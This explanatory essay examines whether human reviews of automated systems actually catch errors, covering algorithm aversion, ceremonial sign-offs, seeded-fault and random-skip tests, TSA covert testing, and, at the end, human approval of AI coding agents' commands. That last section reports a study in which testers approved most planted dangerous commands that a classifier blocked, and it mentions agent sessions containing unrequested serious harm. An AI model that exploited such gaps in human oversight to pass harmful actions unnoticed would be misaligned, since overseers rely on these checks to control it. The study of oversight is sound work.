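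Across the studies that used this task, people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 on a five-point scale, against 3.04 for those who had seen no predictions. Making predictions themselves lowered participants' confidence in their own ability by less, and that drop was not statistically significant. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both human and model predictions saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

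Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In another of the studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected people to get about 17 right, but people got 2. Although both fell far short, participants held the shortfall mainly against the model.

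The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were students and online workers with no reputation for predicting airline traffic, so aversion to algorithms doesn't require a professional identity. The aversion also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. People were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this comparison is between separate experiments. The researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. In later experiments, reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's visible errors became smaller, so people may be less averse to a very accurate system.

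### Why a small right to adjust wins people over

The same three researchers then found an easy way to get more people to accept an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted how students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 1 to 100. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

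In a study of 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. The share rose to 71% among those who could adjust them by up to 10 points, 71% for up to 5 points and 68% for up to 2 points. A 2-point adjustment can't reduce a forecast's error by more than 2 points, so it could do little to correct a model that was off by 17.5. Participants with the 2-point limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average.

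The last experiment suggests how a right to adjust a model's forecasts could persist without improving them. Participants made ten forecasts with the model and then learned how accurate they had been. Satisfaction with the process then fell among those who had been unable to change the model's forecasts but not among those who could, although the second group's results were, if anything, slightly worse. Being able to adjust made people's satisfaction "more impervious to performance feedback". Company staff who could adjust forecasts would be unlikely to ask whether their adjustments were worth making.

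Whether it makes sense to let staff adjust a model's output so that they accept it depends on what they would do otherwise. In a second round, participants chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, and those who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that chance could explain. Those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5. Because participants chose their method, the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the adjustments seem to have helped mainly by persuading people to use the model, and that benefit was large. If staff could refuse to use a system, a harmless ritual may be a reasonable way to win their cooperation. A company whose staff have no such choice gains much less from the ritual.

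The right to adjust may not have to be permanent. Of the participants who had been able to adjust in the first round, 30% chose the unchanged model for the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Most participants still wanted to adjust, but a company could reasonably offer the right for a year and then review how people had used it.

Hospitals make similar bargains. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review on 15 AI tools at Duke Health describes emergency doctors who resisted a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They wanted to keep making the final diagnosis and ordering tests and drugs, so the developers left those tasks to them. The article recommends protecting the work that staff regard as their own, which is sensible advice for getting staff to use a tool. But leaving the final decision to doctors doesn't necessarily mean they will catch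 the tool's errors.

Another Duke tool, for keeping low-risk heart patients out of intensive care, failed within three weeks. One doctor said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job", which sounds like wounded pride. The tool also required emergency doctors to enter extra data for the benefit of a different department, so they had a reasonable objection regardless of pride.

### Radiologists in three departments

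*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists using AI at a teaching hospital in a large American city. The study included more than 500 hours of observation and over 1,000 cases. One department looked for lung cancer, another looked for breast cancer, and the third estimated the age of children's bones. Each had a neural-network tool that had good published results but did not explain its findings. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the tool's result, so the tool served as a check on their judgement.

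All the radiologists clicked on the AI tool, so a log of clicks would have shown full use in every department. But only the lung radiologists regularly let it influence their diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they went back to the scan, zoomed in, changed the contrast and compared older images. One doctor rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his report. Another put a case aside to wait for the tool when it broke down. The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them, and one called the tool "just another step for me to do".

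A general urge to defend their expertise can't explain the difference between the breast and lung radiologists, because they belonged to the same profession and held similar attitudes to AI. Their working conditions differed, however. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and had less than three minutes for each. Lung scans also gave doctors more ways to investigate a mark made by the AI. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a spot, and a mark could help them avoid that. The breast radiologists worried more about whether a spot was cancerous, which an unexplained mark did little to resolve.

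Observation alone can't show whose patients did better. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore the software's marks, because earlier detection software had performed poorly in American breast screening, although their tool was newer. Either way, the software's review of their work was little more than a formality, and lack of time seems to explain this better than pride does.

### Salespeople who pretended to use the model

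Professionals can also protect their expertise by pretending to cooperate. In *Make way for the algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) studied a telecommunications company that introduced analytics to its sales force. The salespeople prided themselves on knowing their customers through personal contact, but the analysts wanted to choose sales opportunities with a model based on large amounts of data. The salespeople did not want this change, so they made a show of complying while avoiding any real change.

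The sales staff's symbolic compliance helped to bring about the change they wanted to avoid. It made the model easier for its supporters to promote, and the promotion encouraged more compliance. The company eventually implemented the change in full, and model predictions replaced personal knowledge of customers as the basis for sales. Pachidi and colleagues call this a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning the shared rules about what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has authority to decide.

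If salespeople falsely record that they used a model, managers will think that it is working and that the staff accept it. Salespeople who object openly can at least demand that their judgement be compared with the model's, but those who pretend to use it give up their best evidence. The company also loses a chance to learn which customers the model judges badly, because the false record hides anything the salespeople may have known that the data lacked.

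### An algorithm that staff could inspect

Staff may overrule a system more often when they can see how it works. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received advice from a simple rule, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received it from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

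The allocators overruled the simple rule more often. Because they could follow its reasoning, they invented explanations for why it was wrong in a particular case and corrected it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

If the allocators had mainly been protecting their status, they should have resisted the opaque model at least as strongly, since it left less room for their skill. Overconfidence fits the result better. But the allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and accepting a colleague's work hurts one's pride less than accepting an outsider's. The study can't fully separate the effect of that knowledge from that of opacity. Nor does the result justify hiding how a company's systems work,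 because staff who can't inspect a system will find it harder to notice a real fault.

Explanations may be unhelpful to medical experts too. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best when they saw a model's prediction without a language model's explanation. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, but non-experts trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong.

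Most of the evidence on professionals who review generative AI still comes from experiments. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) includes Dhruv Khullar's account of an experiment in which doctors who solved cases with ChatGPT did no better than doctors without it, while the chatbot alone did better than both. In a follow-up, the researchers told some doctors to read the AI's opinion first and others to ask it for a second opinion on their own diagnosis. Both groups became more accurate. If simple instructions can help, some of the original doctors probably just didn't know how to use the chatbot and weren't defending their own judgement. But a hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor's review would also need to know whether the instructed doctors beat the chatbot alone.

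### A test that separates identity from information

Reviewers who defend their place in a process nearly always say they know things the system doesn't. If that is why they change its output, their changes should help most where they have such knowledge. The gain from a change is the reduction in the system's error, and forecast value added expresses that reduction as a percentage.

Suppose an allocator reviews 1,000 recommendations. For 100 of them, a store manager has given her information the system lacks, such as the date of a local festival.

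| | Cases | Changed | System's average error (changed cases) | Her average error (changed cases) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has news | 100 | 60 | 20 units | 12 units | 480 units |
| She has no news | 900 | 300 | 10 units | 11 units | −300 units |
| All | 1,000 | 360 | 11.7 units | 11.2 units | 180 units |

Her review helps overall, so she can honestly defend it. But five in six of her changes are not based on news, and together they cancel most of the gain from the rest. If she changed only the 60 cases where she had news, the total gain would be 480 units instead of 180. This is the broken-leg rule that Grove and Meehl wanted someone to test. The pharmaceutical company's forecasts fit the same pattern. People tended to make large changes only when they had solid information, and those changes helped more often than small ones.

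The allocator should record her news before anyone knows the sales, and a colleague should confirm that the system didn't have it. Otherwise she could easily find a reason afterwards for any change that turned out well.

Some experts can't put what they know into words. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. The hospital could vary what she sees instead of asking for her reasons. She would meet the patient in a random half of the cases and get only the file the software had in the other half. If her changes to the software's output help only when she has met the patient, she is learning something from the meeting. If they help equally in both halves, she is using the file better than the software does, and the hospital should keep her review for that reason.

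If her changes help in neither half, private information doesn't explain why she makes them, but she could be overconfident or afraid of blame rather than defending her identity. Showing her the results would help tell these apart, because someone who is merely overconfident should start making fewer changes. The hospital could also show her the same figures as if they came from another department's review. If she finds them convincing when they seem to describe another department but not when they describe her own, her objection is probably not to the evidence.

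## Tests that separate a working review from a ceremonial one

An organization can test a review step in at least six ways. The weakest evidence comes from the review's own paperwork, and the strongest comes from skipping the review in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results. The easier tests are better at exposing a ceremonial review than at confirming a working one. For example, timing can reveal that a clerk who spends two seconds on a document isn't checking it, but it can't confirm that a clerk who spends two minutes is.

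Most examples below use an invented company that receives 1,000 invoices a day. Software matches each invoice to an order and proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or changes.

### Sign-offs and time

A sign-off shows that the company has a review step and who is responsible for it. It can also expose a problem, such as a clerk approving 300 invoices in the same minute or while on holiday. Otherwise, an approval looks the same whether or not the clerk read the invoice. Staff can easily make the records look good by signing after the fact or pasting a standard phrase into the box for reasons.

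Auditors who concentrate on documents may also miss the main danger. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes an Australian government programme that began paying for home insulation in 2009. Until that October, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations. They mostly examined paperwork because they were looking for fraud. Between October and the following February, four installers died, all young men new to the industry who lacked training and supervision.

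Time per case is a better test. Suppose a competent check of an invoice takes 90 seconds. The company could establish this by timing experienced clerks on invoices with known errors. Checking 1,000 invoices would take 25 hours. The clerk works eight hours, so she has less than 29 seconds for each invoice, and the company can tell without any log that she isn't checking them all properly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available. But the median can mislead. A good clerk might approve 900 routine invoices in five seconds each and spend four minutes on each of the 100 that look odd, and her median would still be five seconds. Review time is also easy to fake, since a clerk can leave an invoice open while doing something else.

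When there isn't enough time to check everything properly, checking a sample properly may catch more errors than rushing through all of it. In eight hours the clerk could check 320 invoices properly. If 5% of invoices contain an error and a proper check catches 80% of errors, she would catch about 13 a day. A hurried check of all 1,000 would have to catch 26% of the errors to match that. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every action, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

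### Overrides compared with known errors

An override rate becomes much more useful when the company also knows how often the system is wrong. It can estimate this by having an expert re-examine a random sample of the software's original proposals. The two figures put a ceiling on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ number of overrides ÷ number of errors

Suppose the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 invoices and the clerk overrides 100 of its proposals. Even if every override corrects an error, she has missed 400, so her catch rate can't exceed 20%. If 40 of the overrides are wrong, she has corrected 60 errors, a catch rate of 12%, and created 40 new ones. The company then makes 480 wrong payments instead of 500.

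This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If blocking a correct payment costs the company twice as much as making a wrong one, the clerk's 40 wrong overrides cost more than her 60 right ones save, and the company would be better off without her review.

A high override rate shows only that reviewers could be catching many errors, since all the overrides could be wrong. A clerk who knows that her manager expects her to change 5% of proposals can also meet the target with trivial changes. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair for a clerk who receives 50 faulty invoices a day, but not for the radiologist in the earlier example, whose software was almost always right.

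The same problem arises with a committee that has never rejected a proposal. Suppose it has approved 40 in a row. If a working review would reject one proposal in ten, the chance that it would approve all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If it would reject only one in a hundred, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Someone who initially thought the committee was equally likely to be working or to be approving everything should now put the chance that it works at about 1.5% in the first case and 40% in the second.

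The committee's record therefore means little until someone estimates how many proposals deserved rejection. Outside experts could make this estimate by judging a random sample of proposals without knowing the committee's decisions. The calculation also assumes that the proposals are independent. A committee that wants to look active can occasionally reject an unimportant proposal, which a friendly department can submit for that purpose.

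### A judgement recorded before the system's answer

The company could hide the software's proposal until the clerk has recorded her own. It could then compare her first answer, the software's answer and her final answer with the correct payment.

Suppose she disagrees with the software on 60 invoices but then accepts its answer on 50 of them, and an audit finds she was right about 20 of those 50. She can evidently recognise errors, but either doesn't trust her judgement enough to overrule the software or finds overruling it too much trouble. More training in reading invoices probably wouldn't help her. The company should look at how the software presents its answer and at what happens to clerks who overrule it.

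Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. Ghanem also predicts that a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first will share more of its mistakes. Experiments give this some indirect support, because people who had to form a judgement first relied less on the machine.

Even when the clerk and the software agree, both may have made the same mistake. Recording a judgement first also doesn't guarantee that the clerk will seriously compare it with the software's proposal. The breast radiologists in the hospital study, for example, usually dismissed the software's marks at a glance. A hurried clerk can also enter the most common answer every time and wait for the software's proposal to appear.

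### Seeded faults

To measure the catch rate more directly, the company can plant seeded faults, in this case fake invoices containing known errors. As an illustration, suppose that the clerk catches all 30 of them. A clerk whose true catch rate was 90% would manage this only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). The company can therefore be 95% confident that her catch rate for such errors is at least about 90%. The number of faults needed rises quickly with the catch rate that the company wants to demonstrate:

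| Seeded faults, all caught | Lowest catch rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If she misses even one of the 30, the supported catch rate falls to about 85%.

These figures are valid only if the clerk can't tell which invoices are fake. The company also has to count how many correct invoices she rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every fault. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so a test with thirty duplicate invoices doesn't measure her ability to spot a forged bank account number. A manager who wants a good score can choose easy faults or warn staff that a test is coming.

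Gaube and colleagues list three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. Seeded faults measure how well people detect errors. To find out whether the combination does better than the system alone, the company has to compare the final results of the two.

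### Leaving the review out at random

The strongest test is to let a random selection of low-stakes cases skip the review and compare their outcomes with those of the low-stakes cases that are reviewed. Because the selection is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Testing a review doesn't always require skipping it. If the company keeps the software's original proposals and can later establish the correct payments, it can score each invoice before and after review, as forecast value added does for forecasts. Randomly skipping the review is most useful when the reviewer's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, as it did for the lender described earlier. With its loan officer's review, 5% of borrowers defaulted, but without it the rate could have been anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%.

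The lender could find out by letting a random half of its small loans bypass the officer. If she is preventing many defaults, and the default rate without her is 14.5%, about 150 loans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she is doing slight harm, and the rate without her is 4.5%, the lender would need about 28,000 in each group. It doesn't need that much precision to make a decision. If 3,000 loans in each group produced the same default rate, the lender could rule out a benefit of much more than one percentage point.

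The result may not apply to large loans, which the officer might examine more carefully. People who want to keep the review can undermine the test by classifying nearly every case as high-stakes, or by quietly checking cases that were supposed to skip review. Nobody should remove a check at random if one missed error could kill someone. Seeded faults are usually the best available test in those settings, as long as someone can remove them before they do harm.

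### Fake bombs at American airports

Airport security has long used seeded faults. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener spotted it. The method is safe and makes frequent testing easy, but it tests only whether screeners recognise an image. It can't show whether the machine would have produced a clear image of a real bomb, or whether anyone would have searched the bag properly.

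Covert tests cover more of the process. Undercover testers try to carry guns or simulated bombs through a checkpoint or hide them in checked baggage. In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results of tests by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to The Week's *TSA chief replaced after dismal airport security findings*. Even allowing for chance, three successes in 70 suggest a catch rate of only about 1% to 12% for tests of that kind. Jeh Johnson, the head of the department, said that such numbers "never look good out of context". He had a point, because the rate depends on how hard the tests are, and those details are classified.

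The result did change the procedure. Johnson replaced the TSA's acting head. He also ordered the agency to revise its screening procedures, retrain its officers and retest its equipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. The inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress that the department's response was "swift and definite" and that Johnson had demanded a plan within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results. The Washington Times (2015) reported that investigators who tested eight airports blamed the technology and the TSA's procedures as well as human error, so retraining alone would not have been enough.

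It is less clear that screeners got better at finding weapons. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the tests in a later round. When they asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark". A rate of about 80% would be an improvement on 96%, but only if the tests were equally hard.

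The TSA changed its training more readily than it fixed deeper problems. Between May 2015 and June 2019 it identified 62 risks that might require new training and changed its courses in response to 56 of them, according to HSToday. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that covert testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process the TSA set up in 2015 for serious cases. By September 2018 the process had not resolved any of them, though the TSA had closed one after the responsible office changed its policy. Three had waited four to seven months for anyone to take charge of them. In testimony, GAO (2019) reported that the process had still closed none by June 2019. GAO (2008) had already found that the TSA lacked a systematic way of considering its testers' recommendations.

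The form that testers filled in may have encouraged retraining. For each failure, they had to choose one of three root causes, all of which attributed the failure to the screener: lacking knowledge, lacking skill or not giving the procedure enough importance. GAO found that some testers picked one cause by default after ruling out the other two.

Some of the tests were also unreliable. Airport staff ran their own, and teams from headquarters ran the same scenarios for comparison. At checkpoints, detection rates were higher in the airport staff's tests in all three six-month periods that GAO examined, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit each time. GAO's observers saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that officials always hid the threat in the same bag. Screeners passed every test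 by airport staff that the observers watched but failed many of those by headquarters teams. The TSA was reporting the airport staff's results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of its performance.

Criticism of the tests led the TSA to improve them. The agency concluded that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020, according to GAO, it began a new programme with specially trained teams, standard test items and a planned sample of airports. It also set a 60-day limit for assigning someone to take charge of each serious vulnerability.

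The latest case shows that a good test can still have little effect. In 2025 the department let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general then found that many body scanners could not effectively detect threats hidden in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the TSA had still not formally responded, nearly five months after the inspector general's report.

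### Work that could not have changed anyone's mind

The covert tests of 2015 changed minds within a day, but some safety work never changes any. Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness ("probative" means able to prove something). An activity is probatively blind if it gives people much more confidence in safety than its findings about real problems justify. They define it partly by whether the organization's beliefs stay the same, but a good test of a safe system may also leave beliefs unchanged. A better criterion is whether a bad result was possible and would have changed anyone's mind.

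GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787, put each one through a CT scanner to look for debris and for wrinkles in the windings. It rejected fewer than 1% of them. After two batteries failed on aircraft in January 2013, one of them causing a fire, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect, so a battery would pass whether or not it had them. GS Yuasa could probably have discovered this with a seeded fault, by scanning a battery known to contain debris.

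A pass is evidence of safety only if dangerous systems are less likely to pass than safe ones. Suppose a review passes 98% of safe systems and 95% of dangerous ones. A pass then provides almost no evidence of safety, because it multiplies the odds that a system is safe by only 98 ÷ 95, or about 1.03.

Several later analyses and reviews can also depend on one weak test. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells. Another supplier relied on that conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on the analysis, and the aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's work. Boeing estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two such failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours. By the calculation used for seeded faults, one success supports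 with 95% confidence only the claim that at least 5% of such tests would succeed.

In other cases the test did reveal a problem, and people explained it away. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested whether the cement was sealing the well. The pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed at zero. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside the pipe was supposedly squeezing it. They then ran the test on a smaller pipe and accepted the result as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. During the last flight of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from foam that had struck the wing. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed it was too pessimistic and judged the damage acceptable. Managers had said before the analysis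 began that the foam was not a safety problem.

A result can also come too late. The Deepwater Horizon crew pumped cement into the well before the final laboratory test of it was finished. In the Australian insulation programme, officials treated the starting date as fixed, which gave them a reason not to raise problems that would require a redesign. They told the minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment". After the deaths, the officials said they had relied on the consultants as experts, while the consultants said they had only helped list risks.

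Rae and Alexander suggest that seven conditions lead to probative blindness: strong prior belief in safety, a focus on compliance, counting it as success when no problems turn up, a strong wish for certainty, too little capacity to do the work properly, separation between safety staff and the people who design or run the system, and difficulty responding to bad news. They offer these as cautious hypotheses. They studied four disasters in hindsight and didn't compare them with projects that ended well, so they can't say how common probative blindness is or how often the same conditions do no harm.

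The cases still suggest asking, before a review begins, which finding would make the organization stop and who would act on it. Specifying the finding in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away and exposes a test that can't produce one. Asking who would act addresses cases like the TSA's nine vulnerabilities. Rae and Alexander don't count such cases as probative blindness, because people learned of the danger but did nothing effective about it.

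A useful answer is specific. The invoice company might write that if an expert finds more than 80 wrong proposals in a random sample of 1,000, the finance director will switch off automatic payment the same day. If nobody can name such a finding, the review can't protect the company from bad software, although it may still be useful for training or record-keeping. People could also choose a finding so extreme that it will never occur, so the company could check whether any system it has used, including the ones it regretted, would have produced it.

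### Objections to measuring a review

Some reviews exist to prevent disasters too rare to sample. Removing these reviews at random would be dangerous and uninformative. But a review's value depends on the chance of a failure, the loss it would cause and the review's catch rate, and seeded faults can measure the catch rate without a real disaster. Airports test their bomb screening this way, although hardly any passenger carries a bomb. A serious limit of the method is that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A lack of disasters is also weak evidence that a review works. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 battery cells of similar design in service, and none had overheated in this way. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 4,700 cells.

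A review may also work by deterrence, so that people fix their mistakes before a reviewer sees them. Random removal misses this benefit if nobody knows in advance which cases will skip the review, because people prepare every case with the same care. An organization can measure deterrence by announcing the exemption first. A company with 20 departments could tell ten of them, chosen at random, that their proposals for low-risk tools won't go to the committee for six months. Outside experts would assess proposals from all 20 without knowing which departments were exempt. If the exempt departments' proposals were worse than the others', the committee had been deterring bad ones. With only 20 departments, the company would detect a large effect but could miss a small one.

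Reviewers may work harder when they know they are being tested, as the airport staff's tests suggest. One solution is to keep the tests secret. The TSA's better-run covert testing office told the local security director only just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word would spread. Another solution is to keep testing permanently. If occasional seeded faults keep a clerk alert, the measured catch rate should hold for as long as the company keeps planting them.

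Managers may also distort test results if they are judged on them. In fiscal year 2018 the TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on how closely their own test results matched those of the headquarters teams. This is a better incentive than rewarding high detection rates, because directors who make their own tests too easy widen the gap between the two sets of results. The gap generally shrank in the first half of that year, according to TSA officials, but it remained above the limit at checkpoints.

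The objection that seeded faults may not resemble real ones is harder to answer. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 included 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios its airport testers used the next year involved those lanes. The testers had relied mainly on their own judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. Even seeded faults of the right kind can be too easy to catch, because a system's real errors tend to occur in cases that people also find hard.

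Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio: the share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently seeded errors that she misses. As an illustration, suppose that half the company's invoices are easy and half are hard:

| Invoices | Software makes an error | Clerk misses a seeded error | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
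| Hard half | 9% | 35% | 3.15% |
| All | 5% | 20% | 1.6% |

The clerk misses 20% of the seeded errors but 32% of the software's real errors, because most of the real ones are in the hard half, where she also does worse. Since the software makes errors on 5% of invoices, 1.6% of all invoices get past her with an error, rather than the 1% the company might expect from the seeded test.

To calculate the ratio, the company needs an expert to re-examine a random sample of the invoices the clerk has approved. It can also make its seeded faults more realistic by copying errors the software has made before. It should change them regularly because, as Ghanem points out, anyone who learns the test set can prepare for it. Errors the expert fails to recognise will still be missing from both the sample and the seeded faults, so the measured catch rate will probably be somewhat too high.

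## Human approval of AI agents' work

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running programs, changing files or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses roughly this definition. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software. If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a faulty payment page, it reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the tests and reports what it did.

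People routinely approve or refuse an agent's individual actions through permission prompts. For example, the agent might stop and ask whether it can run a command that deletes a folder. People also review what the agent produces, such as new code or the analysis of an experiment, before anyone relies on it.

Both checks must handle a growing volume of work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Anthropic's IPO filing states that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), each engineer's daily code contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The Decoder reported that Anthropic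 had put the increase at eight times for the second quarter, so either the volume grew very fast or the two figures count code differently.

If a colleague spent 20 minutes a day reading one engineer's code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours a day. Some of the new code may need little checking, but people probably could not read all of it as closely as before.

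### Permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything. But these rates don't measure how many errors users catch.

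Anthropic used a seeded fault to test how well people review an AI agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also gave these commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system, a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions.

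| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People would have to answer every prompt to gain that 0.6 of a percentage point.

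Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. People would probably read each prompt more carefully if there were fewer, but even at the early rate they would approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

Real users might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The classifier doesn't seem to get its high catch rate by blocking almost everything. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

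The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each mode and which sessions the system flags. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. This is an unusual case of an organization measuring a review step, finding it weak and largely removing it. The finding was easy to accept because business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes, and because the prompts had never given anyone the influence that product managers got from their forecast meetings. Many users had also already stopped approving actions.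 By June nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The default still called for a person to approve each action, so this was a clear case of policy–practice decoupling.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this helps only if they read more carefully than the testers did. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and looks in when he needs to, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns the prompts back on and checks each review himself.

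### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People approve fewer of an AI agent's individual steps as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

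Interruptions rise partly because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. The interruption rate excludes refusals, so experienced users may not object more often overall than new users. Many interruptions are also not corrections. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. Users sometimes interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder was less impressed than Anthropic and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

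For routine work, switching from approving each step to watching the agent is probably an improvement, since approving each step seems to catch so little. To find out whether watching catches more, a company could plant the same errors in both kinds of session and count how many errors people stop before they do damage. Watching can't help with an action that is instant and irreversible. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data from its public API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, appeared to be irreversible. A company could keep permission prompts for irreversible actions alone, which at that rate would mean one prompt for every 125 actions.

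The same data give a rough picture of how businesses check their deployed agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where errors are presumably harder to spot. Claude also made these classifications, and it had no access to reviews outside Anthropic's service. The figures also include people who were present but may not have been paying attention.

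### Reviewing the finished work

As people approve fewer of an agent's steps, their review of the result matters more. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Much of the relevant evidence covers how reviewers work rather than how many defects they find or miss.

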